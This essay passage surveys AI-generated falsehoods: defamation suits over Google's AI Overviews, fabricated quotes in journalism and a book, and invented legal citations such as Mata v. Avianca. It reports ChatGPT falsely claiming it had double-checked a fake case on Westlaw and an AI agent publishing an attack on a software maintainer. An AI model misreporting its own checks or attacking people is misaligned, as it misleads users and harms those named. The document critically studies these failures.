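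The order is narrower than some of the headlines about it. Vetrugno (2026) points out in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that it is an interim injunction. It awards no damages, but it bars Google from repeating the false claims, on pain of fines of up to €250,000 per violation. The court refused two of the publishers' requests. One concerned an alleged partnership with a debt collector, which the publishers had not shown to be false. The other concerned the claim that they sold subscriptions by dubious means, which the court said appeared in neither overview. However, the last line of the first overview, as printed in the judgment, has almost exactly those words, though it applies them to a "scheme" rather than to the publishers by name.

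Google said it would appeal. *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules* (Foo, 2026) quotes a spokesman as saying the case was about "specific and narrow errors" and not the basic way AI Overviews display web content. The company maintained that the overwhelming majority of the summaries are accurate. No decision on the appeal had been reported as of December 2026.

Google can cite a Berlin ruling that came four days after the Munich one. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview* reports that the Berlin court regarded AI Overviews as another form of search result. In that trademark case, a perfume company objected to overviews that mentioned its brands and linked to sellers of cheaper imitations. According to Blogspan's *LG Berlin*, the court found that users understand the summaries to be compiled from other websites.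 The Berlin overview repeated what other sites already contained, while the Munich one made a connection that no site had made. Although the courts' reasoning is harder to reconcile, a higher court could accept both outcomes by holding Google directly responsible only for what its software adds. That would still leave a disagreement about some of the Munich claims, such as unanswered phone calls, which may have come from customer reviews. The Munich court held Google responsible for those too, because Google had reworded them as its own.

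An American court might also treat such a summary as Google's own words. Wolf River makes this argument against Google's Section 230 defense, and Eugene Volokh argues in *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that Section 230 would probably not protect a company whose software makes an accusation that isn't in its sources. A plaintiff in the United States would still have to prove fault, which the Munich publishers did not have to do.

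### Starbuck v. Google and the 2.8 million users

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that Google's AI products produced many false accusations against him, including that he had committed child rape, been convicted of assault and shot a man in the leg. Google does not contend that any of these accusations are true. On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court denied Google's motion to dismiss the case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*.

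On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim. Delaware's bar is lower than that of federal courts, since the allegations need only be conceivable rather than plausible. The denial of Google's motion lets Starbuck demand documents and testimony from the company, but it does not establish that anybody else read the accusations, that they harmed him or that Google was at fault.

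The hardest point for Starbuck was publication, which in defamation law means that a statement reached at least one person other than its target. Someone who asks a chatbot about himself has no defamation claim if nobody else sees the answer. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* quotes the judge's reasoning on this point at length. Starbuck said that his children and colleagues had received false statements about him, and that at least two people had approached him about them. He also relied on an answer from Google's AI that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he could not call the AI a habitual source of falsehoods and then ask the court to believe its figure. The judge replied that she could not assume at this stage that the AI never produced a true answer, and that it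 was at least possible that it had records of its users and that the figure was correct.

That reasoning fits the procedural rule, but the number is very weak evidence. A language model can generate a seven-digit figure the same way it generates a wrong birthday, so the figure's precision does not show that the software consulted any log. Google's records could settle the matter, and Starbuck can now ask for them. The judge acknowledged that Starbuck may struggle to prove who received the statements. Starbuck also hopes to use the chatbot's output as evidence of actual malice, a theory Calvert (2026) discusses in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*.

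Google had cited *Walters* and its own disclaimers. Judge Adams replied that Delaware law does not require proof that a recipient believed the statement. Also, the Georgia judge in *Walters* had assessed how a reasonable reader would understand the statement only after both sides had gathered evidence. Judge Adams left the effect of the disclaimers for later because nobody had yet shown which users saw which warnings.

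### Comparing the four readers

| Case | What the company pointed to | How the court saw the reader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt* | Link to the correct policy | Need not check one part of a company's site against another | Customer won |
| *Walters* | Warnings and terms of use | Knows that ChatGPT errs and checks before believing it | OpenAI won without a trial |
| Munich | Links and public awareness of AI errors | Reads only the summary and has no reason to check | Interim order against Google |
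| *Starbuck* | Disclaimers | Left open until there is evidence | Case continues |

The Georgia and Munich rulings differ partly because the facts did. The Munich judges stressed that the overview gave no sign of being unreliable. ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not open the document, and a German court might well have given weight to such a specific sign. In the publishers' case, a Georgia judge would have found no such refusal, only general warnings and links. The publishers might then have got past the first ground but lost on the second, for lack of evidence that Google had been negligent.

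The courts disagree about what readers do once they know that AI makes mistakes. The Georgia judge inferred that readers who know this will check. The Munich court accepted that users may know they should check, but still expected many of them to stop at the summary. Its view allows for a reader who is skeptical in general but doesn't verify a particular answer, while the Georgia judge's view hardly does. No court in these cases had measurements of how people behave.

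In *Starbuck*, checking the accusations counted in the plaintiff's favor. Two people asked Starbuck whether the accusations were true, and Judge Adams took this as a sign that they had not dismissed them. Riehl also looked into an accusation, but he said he had disbelieved the answer from the start, and his inquiry helped to defeat Walters's claim. Someone who asks the accused person for confirmation may be half convinced already, so checking alone does not show what a reader believes.

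### Who should carry the risk

The companies' best argument is that only the reader knows what depends on an answer. The same question about a contractor may come from somebody settling an argument or from somebody about to spend $150,000, and Google cannot easily tell them apart. The second reader has a good reason to open the links. Judge Cason's objection to strict liability is also persuasive, since no developer can yet guarantee error-free answers, and making developers liable for every mistake could lead them to withdraw a product that is useful far more often than it is harmful. Such a rule might also discourage true warnings about real frauds. The think tank AEI also welcomes the *Walters* result because it rewards companies for being open about their products' faults. OpenAI, for instance, tells users in its terms not to treat its output as a sole source of truth.

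This argument works best when the reader bears the loss, as Moffatt did, and even there it failed because the company was answering questions about its own rules. It is much weaker in defamation. A publisher whose customers read that it runs a scam never agreed to OpenAI's or Google's terms, and cannot make those customers click on a link. For such a victim a warning is useful only if it actually changes what readers believe. If its mere presence were enough to defeat a claim, every company would add one, whether or not anybody read it. (Lawyers who file invented cases are in a different position, because courts expect them to check what they sign.)

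Having readers do the checking also wastes time when many people see the same claim. If a thousand people each spent five minutes comparing a summary with its sources, they would spend more than 80 hours on work the company could do once. The time saved is smaller in practice because the software may write a new summary for each search, but the company, unlike its readers, can automate the comparison.

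A possible compromise is to hold a company responsible only after someone has told it about a specific error. This answers the objection that nobody can review every summary in advance. The Munich court said such a limit might be worth considering, and found that the publishers would have met it. Walters would not have met it, because he never asked for a correction. In Mondaq's *When ChatGPT Lies*, lawyers advise future plaintiffs to collect proof of such notice, of harm, and of people relying on the answer. However, notice comes too late if a customer has already cancelled a contract. The company also has to do more than delete one text. Eight days after the publishers complained to Google, a new search produced much the same accusations.

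## Invented quotes in news articles and a book about truth

Journalists agree that a writer should check a quote before publishing it. Yet in 2026, three experienced writers published quotes attributed to people who had never said them. One was a reporter who covered artificial intelligence, another was a former newspaper editor who wrote about journalistic standards, and the third wrote a book about what AI does to truth. All three had used chatbots to handle their source material.

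### A reporter's outline at Ars Technica

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a popular Python charting library, rejected a code change from an account called MJ Rathbun. The account appeared to belong to an AI agent, a language model set up to act online by itself, and it soon published a post attacking Shambaugh by name. He described what happened on his blog. On 13 February the technology site Ars Technica ran a story about it, with quotes it attributed to his blog. One quote, which Shambaugh had not written, began, "AI agents can research individuals, generate personalized narratives, and publish them online at scale".

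Shambaugh pointed out the error in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. His blog blocks AI programs from copying its pages, and he guessed that somebody at Ars had asked ChatGPT or a similar tool to fetch quotes, which it made up when it could not open the page. That would have been much the same failure as in *Walters v. OpenAI*, where ChatGPT summarized a lawsuit it could not open.

Ken Fisher, the site's editor-in-chief, published a note on the Sunday confirming that an AI tool had generated the quotes. He said the incident appeared to be isolated but did not explain how the quotes got into the story. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the note at length.

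Benj Edwards, the reporter responsible, explained what happened in a statement. Tobitt (2026) reproduces much of it in *AI in journalism*, a running list of such cases kept by the trade publication Press Gazette. Edwards wanted verbatim passages from Shambaugh's post for his outline, and tried an experimental tool built on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. The tool refused because the post described harassment. He pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words, which went into his notes and then into the article. Harrison Dupré writes in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* that Edwards was working from bed with a fever at the time.

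If Edwards is right, ChatGPT had the whole post in its input and still produced different words, so Shambaugh was wrong to guess that the block on his blog was the cause. That would be more worrying, since a writer who has supplied the source may feel safe. But Edwards's account is the only detailed one, and it doesn't make clear whether he or ChatGPT put the sentences in quotation marks. Fisher's phrase "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool" suggests that ChatGPT did, but he may not have meant it so precisely.

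Searching the blog post for any of the quotes would have exposed the problem in seconds. Emailing Shambaugh would also have exposed it. He talked to several reporters that week but never heard from Ars. Kyle Orland shared the byline, but Edwards said Orland had no part in the error. Nobody else at the site seems to have compared the quotes with the post either, and Shambaugh caught the error himself. Ars withdrew the story that Friday, according to 404 Media, and later dismissed Edwards.

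The site also tightened its rules to bar staff from using AI tools to generate, extract or summarize anything they then attribute to a named source, even as a paraphrase. The new rule covers both what Edwards set out to do and what went wrong. A reporter could extract quotes with software and then search for each one in the original, but someone working with a fever might forget to search, and the new rule doesn't depend on that step.

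### How a summary becomes a quotation

Peter Vandermeersch edited two leading newspapers, *De Standaard* in Brussels and *NRC* in Amsterdam, and then ran the Irish branch of their owner, Mediahuis. In October 2025 he became the group's fellow for "Journalism and Society" and started a newsletter about journalism. DutchNews' *Former NRC editor suspended for using AI quotes which are fake* reports that *NRC* investigated and found fake quotes in 15 of the 53 pieces he had written since then. Desmarais (2026), in *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes*, reports that there were dozens of fake quotes and that seven of the people quoted confirmed they never said the words.

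In *I am admitting my mistake*, Vandermeersch (2026) explained that he had summarized reports with ChatGPT, Perplexity and a Google tool, trusted the summaries and worked from them. He wrote both that he should have presented the words as paraphrases instead of quotes and that language models produce "irresistible quotes" that a writer is tempted to use.

A chatbot's paraphrase can become a false quote in two ways. Suppose a report spends three pages arguing that reporters should explain more background, and a chatbot condenses this to "The author argues that news needs context more than speed." The writer copies the sentence into their notes and, a week later, may mistake it for the author's own wording and add quotation marks. Alternatively, the chatbot may add the marks itself, perhaps because the user asked for the best quotes or because articles about reports usually contain some. In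 both cases, the words are still attributed to the author, but the writer has lost track of who chose them.

The Irish Times' *Peter Vandermeersch controversy illustrates AI challenge more vividly than anything he wrote* (2026) points out that a writer who turns a summary into direct speech is more at fault than one who copies an invented quote. Both fail to verify the quote, but the first also adds the quotation marks himself. Vandermeersch didn't say how many of his quotes arose in each way.

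Emily Bell, a journalism professor at Columbia University, was among the people he misquoted. He quoted her as saying that "the next frontier of journalism is not immersive technology, but immersive understanding". When *NRC* asked whether she had said it, she replied, "I certainly hope not, because it makes me sound like an idiot". In *Did I Really Say That?* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2026), she rejects the idea that he had merely failed to mark a paraphrase, because there was nothing to paraphrase. He had attributed quotes to eight commentators in a special issue of that magazine on the future of journalism, but none of the eight appeared in it.

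Her objection seems decisive for that post. Careless use of quotation marks can't explain why the post named eight people who weren't in the magazine, so either the summary was already false or Vandermeersch invented the quotes himself, which he implicitly denies. His milder description may still fit some of the other posts. Checking the special issue was even easier than searching for a sentence, since he only had to look for the names.

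Even an honest paraphrase can misrepresent a person's position when it appears in quotation marks. In spring 2026 *The New York Times* quoted the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre as demanding that "turncoats", members of parliament who had switched parties, resign at once and run again. According to the paper's correction, which Tobitt reproduces, an AI tool had summarized his views and presented the summary as a quotation. Poilievre had not used the word "turncoats". In the speech that the paper now quotes, he proposed a different policy, in calmer language: constituents should be able to petition to remove such members. The correction appeared more than two weeks after the article.

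At the Danish newspaper *Berlingske*, the cause was closer to Shambaugh's guess. A journalist used an AI tool to summarize expert quotes from an earlier article, but the tool never received the article and made up the results. The newspaper removed seven paragraphs. A chatbot can therefore produce a false quote whether or not it has the source, and the output may look the same in both cases.

Menno van den Bos, a freelance journalist working on the story for *NRC*, Vandermeersch's former paper, exposed Vandermeersch. He looked for the quotes in the publications Vandermeersch had named, then checked with the people quoted. Vandermeersch had known for months that two of his articles contained false quotes, and had corrected neither. The *Sunday Independent* and the *Belfast Telegraph* had reprinted some of his posts, and *The Irish Times* faults him for not alerting their editors, who had reported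 to him as chief executive until the previous autumn. Both papers have since removed the pieces. Mediahuis suspended Vandermeersch in March.

### A book after five rounds of editing

Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth: How AI Reshapes Reality* had editors, proofreaders, a foreword by the Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa and an excerpt in *Wired*. Five days after it came out, Benjamin Mullin, a media reporter at *The New York Times*, asked Rosenbaum for the source of one quote. Two days later, the *Times* reported more than half a dozen false or misattributed quotes in the sections it had reviewed.

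The New York Times' *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up* sets out four people's replies in detail:

| Person quoted | What the book printed | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Kara Swisher, technology journalist | A remark comparing a language model to a mirror | She never said it |
| Lisa Feldman Barrett, psychologist | Two quotes from her book *How Emotions Are Made* | Neither is in the book, and she disagrees with them |
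| Meredith Broussard, New York University professor | A passage from her book *Artificial Unintelligence* | The words are hers, but from a 2023 radio interview |
| Lee McIntyre, research fellow in philosophy of science | Two phrases about falsehood as a political strategy | The first is accurate; he did not say the second verbatim |

A hasty check would miss the last two. Someone who searched for Broussard's words might have found the interview and been satisfied that she had said them, although the citation was still unsupported. Looking up McIntyre's first phrase would have turned up a match, and the reader might not have checked the second. McIntyre also told the paper that the ideas agreed with his work, so even a reader who knew his books well would have had little reason to be suspicious.

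In May Rosenbaum acknowledged "a handful" of such quotes. By October the number was 26, according to the summary of his essay in *Fortune*. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) says he wrote the book himself over four years and used AI to organize research, summarize documents and refine his language. He had disclosed this use of AI in the book's acknowledgments. During 15 months of editing, he says, the AI "fixed" some quotes it could improve.

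Polishing text with a chatbot is a third way for errors to get into print. The chatbot rewrites the whole paragraph, including any quotes, and the author may notice only that it reads better. McIntyre's half-genuine quote looks like a result of this. Broussard's does not, because polishing changes a quote's wording rather than its source, and hers was worded correctly but attributed to the wrong source. Barrett's quotes are also hard to explain this way, since they express views she says she would never hold. Some of the errors probably entered earlier, during research.

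The book went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, but most editing doesn't involve checking whether quotes are genuine. Editors consider whether a chapter makes its case and whether its sentences are clear, while proofreaders look for errors in spelling, punctuation and the format of the notes. They may question a quote that seems odd or a reference that looks incomplete, and Rosenbaum says his did challenge citations. But a well-written fabricated quote with a plausible reference gives them no reason to question it.

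In his essay, Rosenbaum says that dead links, false DOIs and quotes without a source were easy to spot, and he and his editors removed them. Some errors that "read cleanly" stayed in. The finished book probably contained fewer fabrications than the drafts, but the editing made the remaining ones harder to find, because it removed the obvious errors that would have warned a reader.

Checking all of the book's more than 400 citations would have been laborious but possible. At ten minutes each, 400 would take about 67 hours, or less than two working weeks out of those 15 months. Checking only the direct quotes would presumably have been quicker. Anybody involved in the book could have asked, as Mullin did, whether there was a citation for a quote from an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the US military's research agency.

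Rosenbaum has since corrected the Swisher quote and confirmed the new wording with her by text message. In the same essay, however, he says he asked ChatGPT to clarify OpenAI's position on truth, and he prints the answer as a quotation from "ChatGPT, OpenAI". The label correctly identifies the source, but ChatGPT's answer isn't evidence of what the company thinks. He would have needed a statement from somebody who works there.

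Journalists' review of machine-written text has a similar weakness. Reporters at the American newspaper chain McClatchy now have to compare AI-written copy with their own reporting, and CJR describes an article in which they missed a mistake. McClatchy replied that its journalists had confirmed the article was factual, and that an editor changed it only because it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement. Even by McClatchy's account, the reviewers missed an unclear attribution.

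### Why a list of scandals gives no rate

The October 2026 version of Press Gazette's list includes several kinds of failure. The *Chicago Sun-Times* and the *Philadelphia Inquirer* published a summer reading list containing books that do not exist. A writer using the name Victoria Goldiee placed articles with several publications, and people quoted in them denied speaking to her. *Science* magazine published a piece by someone impersonating a real freelancer and found out three months later. Two of the quotes in it had already appeared in other writers' stories. Magazines and websites quoted a supposed art therapist, Eleni Nicolaou, more than 30 times before Press Gazette questioned who she was. Even an accurate quote from her could have misled readers about who was speaking.

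Some entries involve no known falsehood. The *Financial Times*, for example, added a note to a Harvard economist's column because he had broken the paper's rules by using AI to condense it. Counting the entries therefore wouldn't even show how many fabrications people have discovered.

Calculating a rate also requires the number of articles written with AI help and an estimate of how many errors go unnoticed. Suppose there were 10,000 such articles and people had found fabricated quotes in 20 of them. If they notice half of all cases, the total is 40, or 0.4% of the articles, but if they notice one in fifty, it is 1,000, or 10%. We can't tell from the list which figure is closer. The list probably also overrepresents famous victims and embarrassing circumstances, since a false quote attributed to an unknown councillor in a local paper may never reach a trade publication in London.

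Two of the cases allow an error rate to be calculated. In 2023 the technology site CNET audited 77 articles written with its own AI tool and corrected 41 of them, or 53%. Its editor said that only a small number needed substantial correction, and that the other problems included transposed numbers and incomplete company names. Vandermeersch's 15 out of 53 is 28%. Both audits began because somebody had already found an error, and each covers one tool or one writer, so neither figure is a fair estimate for journalism as a whole. They show that the first error somebody notices can be one of many, but at Ars Technica, Fisher reviewed recent work and found no others.

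### Writers who knew the risk

Edwards had reported on AI for years, Vandermeersch had warned colleagues about this mistake, and Rosenbaum was writing about believable falsehoods. All three knew that chatbots invent things, but they still printed invented quotes without checking them.

Haste partly explains the case of Edwards, who was ill and rushing to finish, but it explains little about a newsletter that ran for months and even less about a book that took four years. The writers' own expertise may be a better explanation, because it made the false quotes attractive. A journalist learns to recognize a short, vivid sentence that makes the article's point, and a language model is very good at producing one. The Irish Times found Bell's supposed remark superficially plausible but inane, and added that media executives talked like that long before AI. Someone who had spent decades listening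 to them might well have noticed nothing strange.

Reporters are also used to trusting their own notes, because until recently anything in quotation marks there had come from a recording, a document or a conversation. Once Edwards had the paraphrase in his outline, it looked like material he had already collected. Trusting notes used to save time without much risk, but it became dangerous when he changed how he gathered the material.

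Reputation can also discourage other people from checking. Les Perreaux, a Canadian editor who published work by an apparently invented author because other outlets had done so, called this a "trust cascade" in which publication becomes a credential. Something similar may have happened when newspapers reprinted the newsletter of their former chief executive. Fintan O'Toole, an Irish columnist quoted by Bell, suggests less charitably that Vandermeersch was thinking like an executive looking for ways to cut jobs. There is little direct evidence for either explanation.

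The three cases became known partly because they are ironic. A reporter who covers AI and is caught out by it makes a better story than an unknown blogger who makes the same mistake, so these cases do not show that experts are more careless than other people. Expertise also helped to expose the mistakes, as two professional journalists, van den Bos and Mullin, uncovered two of the three cases.

### What the quoted person can see

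Shambaugh knew without any research that he had not written the sentence attributed to him, but readers could not immediately rule out an innocent explanation. One commented on Shambaugh's blog that he had at first considered whether Shambaugh had edited the post after Ars copied from it.

Quoted people can also judge the content better than most editors could. Barrett said that she would never describe emotions as "reactions", and that the signals the book called emotional and social become emotional or social only when the brain gives them meaning. To a general reader, the sentences attributed to her in Rosenbaum's book sound like what a psychologist of emotion might say.

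But people who speak in public for a living forget much of what they have said, so they can't always tell whether a quote is real. McIntyre told the *Times* only that, to his knowledge, he had never used the phrase. Bell spent many minutes looking for the remark attributed to her. Google's AI Overview directed her to someone else's speech, which quoted her on a different subject. If she had been less sure of her own views, she might have taken that as a sign that the quote was real.

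People can object to a false quote only if they see the article. Shambaugh was following the coverage of his story and caught the error within hours. Vandermeersch's newsletter ran from October to March before van den Bos published his findings, and CJR heard about its false quotes from him. Some quotes have nobody who could object, such as the one that first caught Mullin's attention in *The Future of Truth*, which was attributed to an unnamed researcher.

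## Invented authorities in court filings and a government report

Other lawyers can catch an invented court decision by trying to look it up, even though it has no speaker to deny it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made fabricated citations notorious, the airline's lawyers reported within two weeks of their opponent's filing that they could not find most of the cases it cited.

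### How Steven Schwartz got his cases

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight to New York in 2019. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit because Mata had missed the two-year limit in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused this limit. Schwartz had worked in state courts for 30 years, and his firm's research service, Fastcase, gave him little access to federal cases. Weiser and Schweber (2023), in *The ChatGPT Lawyer Explains Himself*, report that Schwartz had heard of ChatGPT from his children and thought it was a "super search engine".

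In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Judge Castel (2023) reviewed Schwartz's prompts to ChatGPT. Schwartz first told it to argue his position, rather than asking whether the position was right, and it did so without citing a case. He then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases. Each request assumed that such cases existed, and ChatGPT generated some each time.

At least six of the cited decisions did not exist. *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* named three real judges, but its docket number and its page in the Federal Reporter, the standard series of federal appeal decisions, belonged to other cases. The text began with a claim over the death of George Varghese, then switched to Anish Varghese, who had lost his seat on an overbooked flight. Another invented decision, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cited itself as precedent.

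Schwartz confirmed two of ChatGPT's cases on Fastcase. He could not find *Varghese*, which should have warned him that the case might be fake, but he explained the result away. He told the court he had supposed that the case might be unpublished, under appeal or hard to access. The first explanation makes little sense for a case with a Federal Reporter citation. His reasoning is easier to follow given his mistaken belief that ChatGPT searched more widely than any other tool, which would lead him to expect it to find cases that the others lacked.

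### Asking ChatGPT whether the case was real

Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and it answered yes. When he asked for the source, it apologized for the confusion and wrote that "upon double-checking" it had found the case on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main legal databases, according to Mondaq's copy of the exchange. It gave a similar assurance about the other cases.

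It isn't certain when Schwartz asked the chatbot. In an affidavit of 25 May 2023, he presented its replies as assurances that had misled him. In June he said he had asked only after the judge threatened sanctions on 4 May, that he already suspected the answer would be false, and that the reply confirmed his suspicion. The familiar story, in which the chatbot reassured him before he filed, depends on the first account. Castel took the change of story as evidence of bad faith.

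The answer was worth very little whenever he asked, because a follow-up question gives the model no new evidence unless the software runs a search. The model's input contains a conversation that treats *Varghese* as real, so "Yes" is a likely continuation whether or not the case exists.

A check is more useful the more its results differ between real and invented cases. Suppose that half of a lawyer's citations are fake, and that the chatbot confirms 95% of the real ones and 90% of the fakes. Its confirmation then lowers the chance that a citation is fake from 50% to 49%. If a legal database finds 98% of real cases and wrongly matches 1% of fakes, a match lowers that chance from 50% to about 1%. These percentages are made up, but a check that confirms nearly every citation can't help much, whatever the exact figures.

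Kalai and his co-authors ask a question twice and compare the answers, which works better because an invented detail often changes from one attempt to the next. A chatbot that searches a case-law database can also do better, though the evidence then comes from the database. A later experiment suggests that a second AI source can help too.

Lawyers still ask chatbots to correct their own errors. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer who wrote a brief with Claude. After a law clerk found fabricated quotes in the draft, the lawyer asked Claude to fix them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotes that were missing from the cited decisions or misrepresented them. Lawyers may still be tempted to do this with better models. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*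 summarizes an analysis of 20 models in which the newer ones hardly ever invented academic sources but favored their own writing more strongly than older models did. This preference doesn't show that a model would approve a false case, but it is a reason to doubt its ability to proofread its own work.

### What the judge punished

Castel wrote that there was nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool. Federal Rule 11 requires anyone who signs a filing, including people without a lawyer, to first make "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances." Schwartz was not admitted to that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed for Mata. LoDuca, who had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years and trusted him, had read the brief for flow and grammar but had not read any of the cases in it.

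Much of the misconduct came after the original filing. On 15 March, Avianca's lawyers listed seven decisions they could not locate. LoDuca forwarded their brief to Schwartz without reading it, and neither man withdrew the citations. When the judge ordered copies of the cases in April, LoDuca asked for more time, falsely claiming to be on vacation when it was Schwartz who was away. They then submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had written. They did not admit where the cases came from until 25 May. The judge wrote that the record would "look quite different" if they had admitted what they had done soon after the first challenge.

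The law partly explains this emphasis. A judge who raises Rule 11 sanctions without a request from the other side has to find bad faith, so poor research alone would not have been enough. An opponent who asks for sanctions need only show that the filing was unreasonable, but must first give the other side 21 days to withdraw it. Either way, a lawyer who corrects the mistake promptly is much safer than one who defends it. The two lawyers and their firm had to pay a total of $5,000 and write to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

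### More than 2,300 decisions

The legal ethics professor Stephen Gillers told Weiser and Schweber that the worldwide publicity would at least deter other lawyers. It may have deterred some, but Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, had collected 206 cases by July 2025 (MPR News, 2025) and 2,334 by the time Robert (2026) wrote *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

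Most of the filings came from people representing themselves, according to Hicks's *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026). Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) cites a LawDistrict analysis in which such people accounted for 60% of the American cases. Of the 3,609 errors LawDistrict sorted by type, 53% were citations of nonexistent cases, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations. Checking only whether each case exists would therefore miss nearly half of the errors.

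The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 new cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools. The finding that new models seldom invent academic references supports this explanation, as does lawyers' growing use of AI. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. If more people use the tools and fewer get caught, the tools or the checking must have improved, unless courts have stopped remarking on the errors.

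Some of the fall may disappear, however, because Charlotin also adds older decisions as he finds them, and he has had the least time to find those from the latest quarters. The software vendor Vaquill recorded a total of 2,184 cases on 10 October. By 23 November the total had grown by 150, but only 117 cases were from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were probably decisions from earlier quarters.

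Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, counts court decisions rather than filings. It includes a case if the court found or implied that a party relied on fabricated material, and generally leaves out allegations alone. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) gives three reasons why the true number must be higher: many fabrications go unnoticed, judges don't mention all those they notice, and most decisions come from state trial courts whose rulings are hard to search. Comparisons between countries are also unreliable. Charlotin's database had 59 British cases in June, while the barrister Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, reached 100 in October by also counting suspected cases.

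Like Press Gazette's list of journalism cases, the database can't provide an error rate. Charlotin told Robert that there were not that many cases, all things considered. That is reasonable given how many documents courts receive, but he was judging only from the cases that came to light.

### Sanctions in 2026

Fines have not risen steadily since *Mata*. The Louisiana lawyer had to pay $1,000 and take a three-hour course, even though the judge wrote in May 2026 that ignorance of the risks was "no longer an excuse". Legal Reader puts recorded monetary sanctions at more than $1.15 million in total. That averages about $1,000 for each of the 1,116 American cases Charlotin had listed by June, but penalties for similar errors have ranged from a warning to a suspension.

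The other consequences can be worse than the fine. In a class action that the law firm Duane Morris describes, the plaintiffs' lawyer paid a fine of only $250. But the judge also struck out the motion, referred the lawyer for discipline and found him unfit to represent the class, which prevented him from seeking approval of its settlement again. His clients had not written the motion, but their case ended in a dismissal in January 2026. People who represent themselves can also lose their cases this way. Eight days before the *Mata* ruling, a Maine court dismissed one such person's complaint and ordered payment of the other side's costs.

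A 2026 change to Florida's court rules requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*. Specialist legal research tools often link to real cases, so checking only that a case exists can miss errors. The library cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17% to 33% in such tools, though newer versions may do better.

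### A real article with an invented title

A lawyer for Anthropic introduced a fabrication in 2025 without asking a language model for any research. Music publishers were suing Anthropic over song lyrics, and the two sides disagreed about how many of Claude's conversations the company had to hand over as a sample. Anthropic's expert, Olivia Chen, cited an article in *The American Statistician* to support her proposal. At a hearing on 13 May, the publishers' lawyer said that the supposed author and the publisher had confirmed the article did not exist, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Expert Accused of Citing Fake Article in AI Lawsuit* (2025).

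Dukanovic (2025), one of Anthropic's lawyers, gave the explanation two days later in *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365*. A colleague had found a real article with a Google search. Dukanovic gave Claude the link and asked for a properly formatted legal citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link, but a wrong title and wrong authors. The formatting also changed the title of a second source and added the word "Lower" to a company's name in a third.

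Reference software formats a citation by copying the author's name from one field to another and changing the punctuation around it. A language model generates the name again, and it may generate a different one. The publishers asked how Claude could have ignored the details of the article it had received, but it may never have received them. Dukanovic mentions only a link, and the web address of a journal article often contains codes for the journal and year but not the title or authors. If Claude did not open the page, it would have had to guess the title and authors, which are the parts it got wrong.

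The legal team opened the link, read the article, confirmed that it supported Chen's point and corrected the volume and page numbers. They did not notice that the title at the top of the page differed from the one in the footnote, probably because they had chosen the article themselves and had no reason to doubt its name.

Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the citation "a plain and simple AI hallucination" in her *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025). She accepted that a person had found the article and that nobody had let AI replace their own judgment, but she did not understand how a manual check had missed a completely different title. A standing order in the case also required the lead lawyer to verify filings personally, and the lead lawyer had not done so. She struck the paragraph that relied on the article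 and wrote that the error undermined the credibility of Chen's whole declaration.

That mattered because the size of the sample depended on the margin of error Chen was defending. The standard formula is

n ≈ z²(1 − p) / (pε²)

where n is the number of conversations, z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, p is the expected share of relevant conversations (0.00006 here) and ε is the margin of error relative to p. Anthropic's proposed margin of 25% requires about 1 million conversations, and the publishers' 5% about 26 million. The judge chose 11.3%, which gives the 5 million she ordered. She named Chen's damaged credibility as one factor, but both experts had accepted anything from 10% to 25% as valid, so she might have chosen the same figure anyway.

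The publishers also disputed whether the real article supported Chen. In Concord Music Group's *Publishers’ Response to Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (2025), they pointed out that the article recommends a range of 10% to 50%, while Anthropic had called 25% "widely accepted". The range includes 25%, but the article does not single out that figure.

### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

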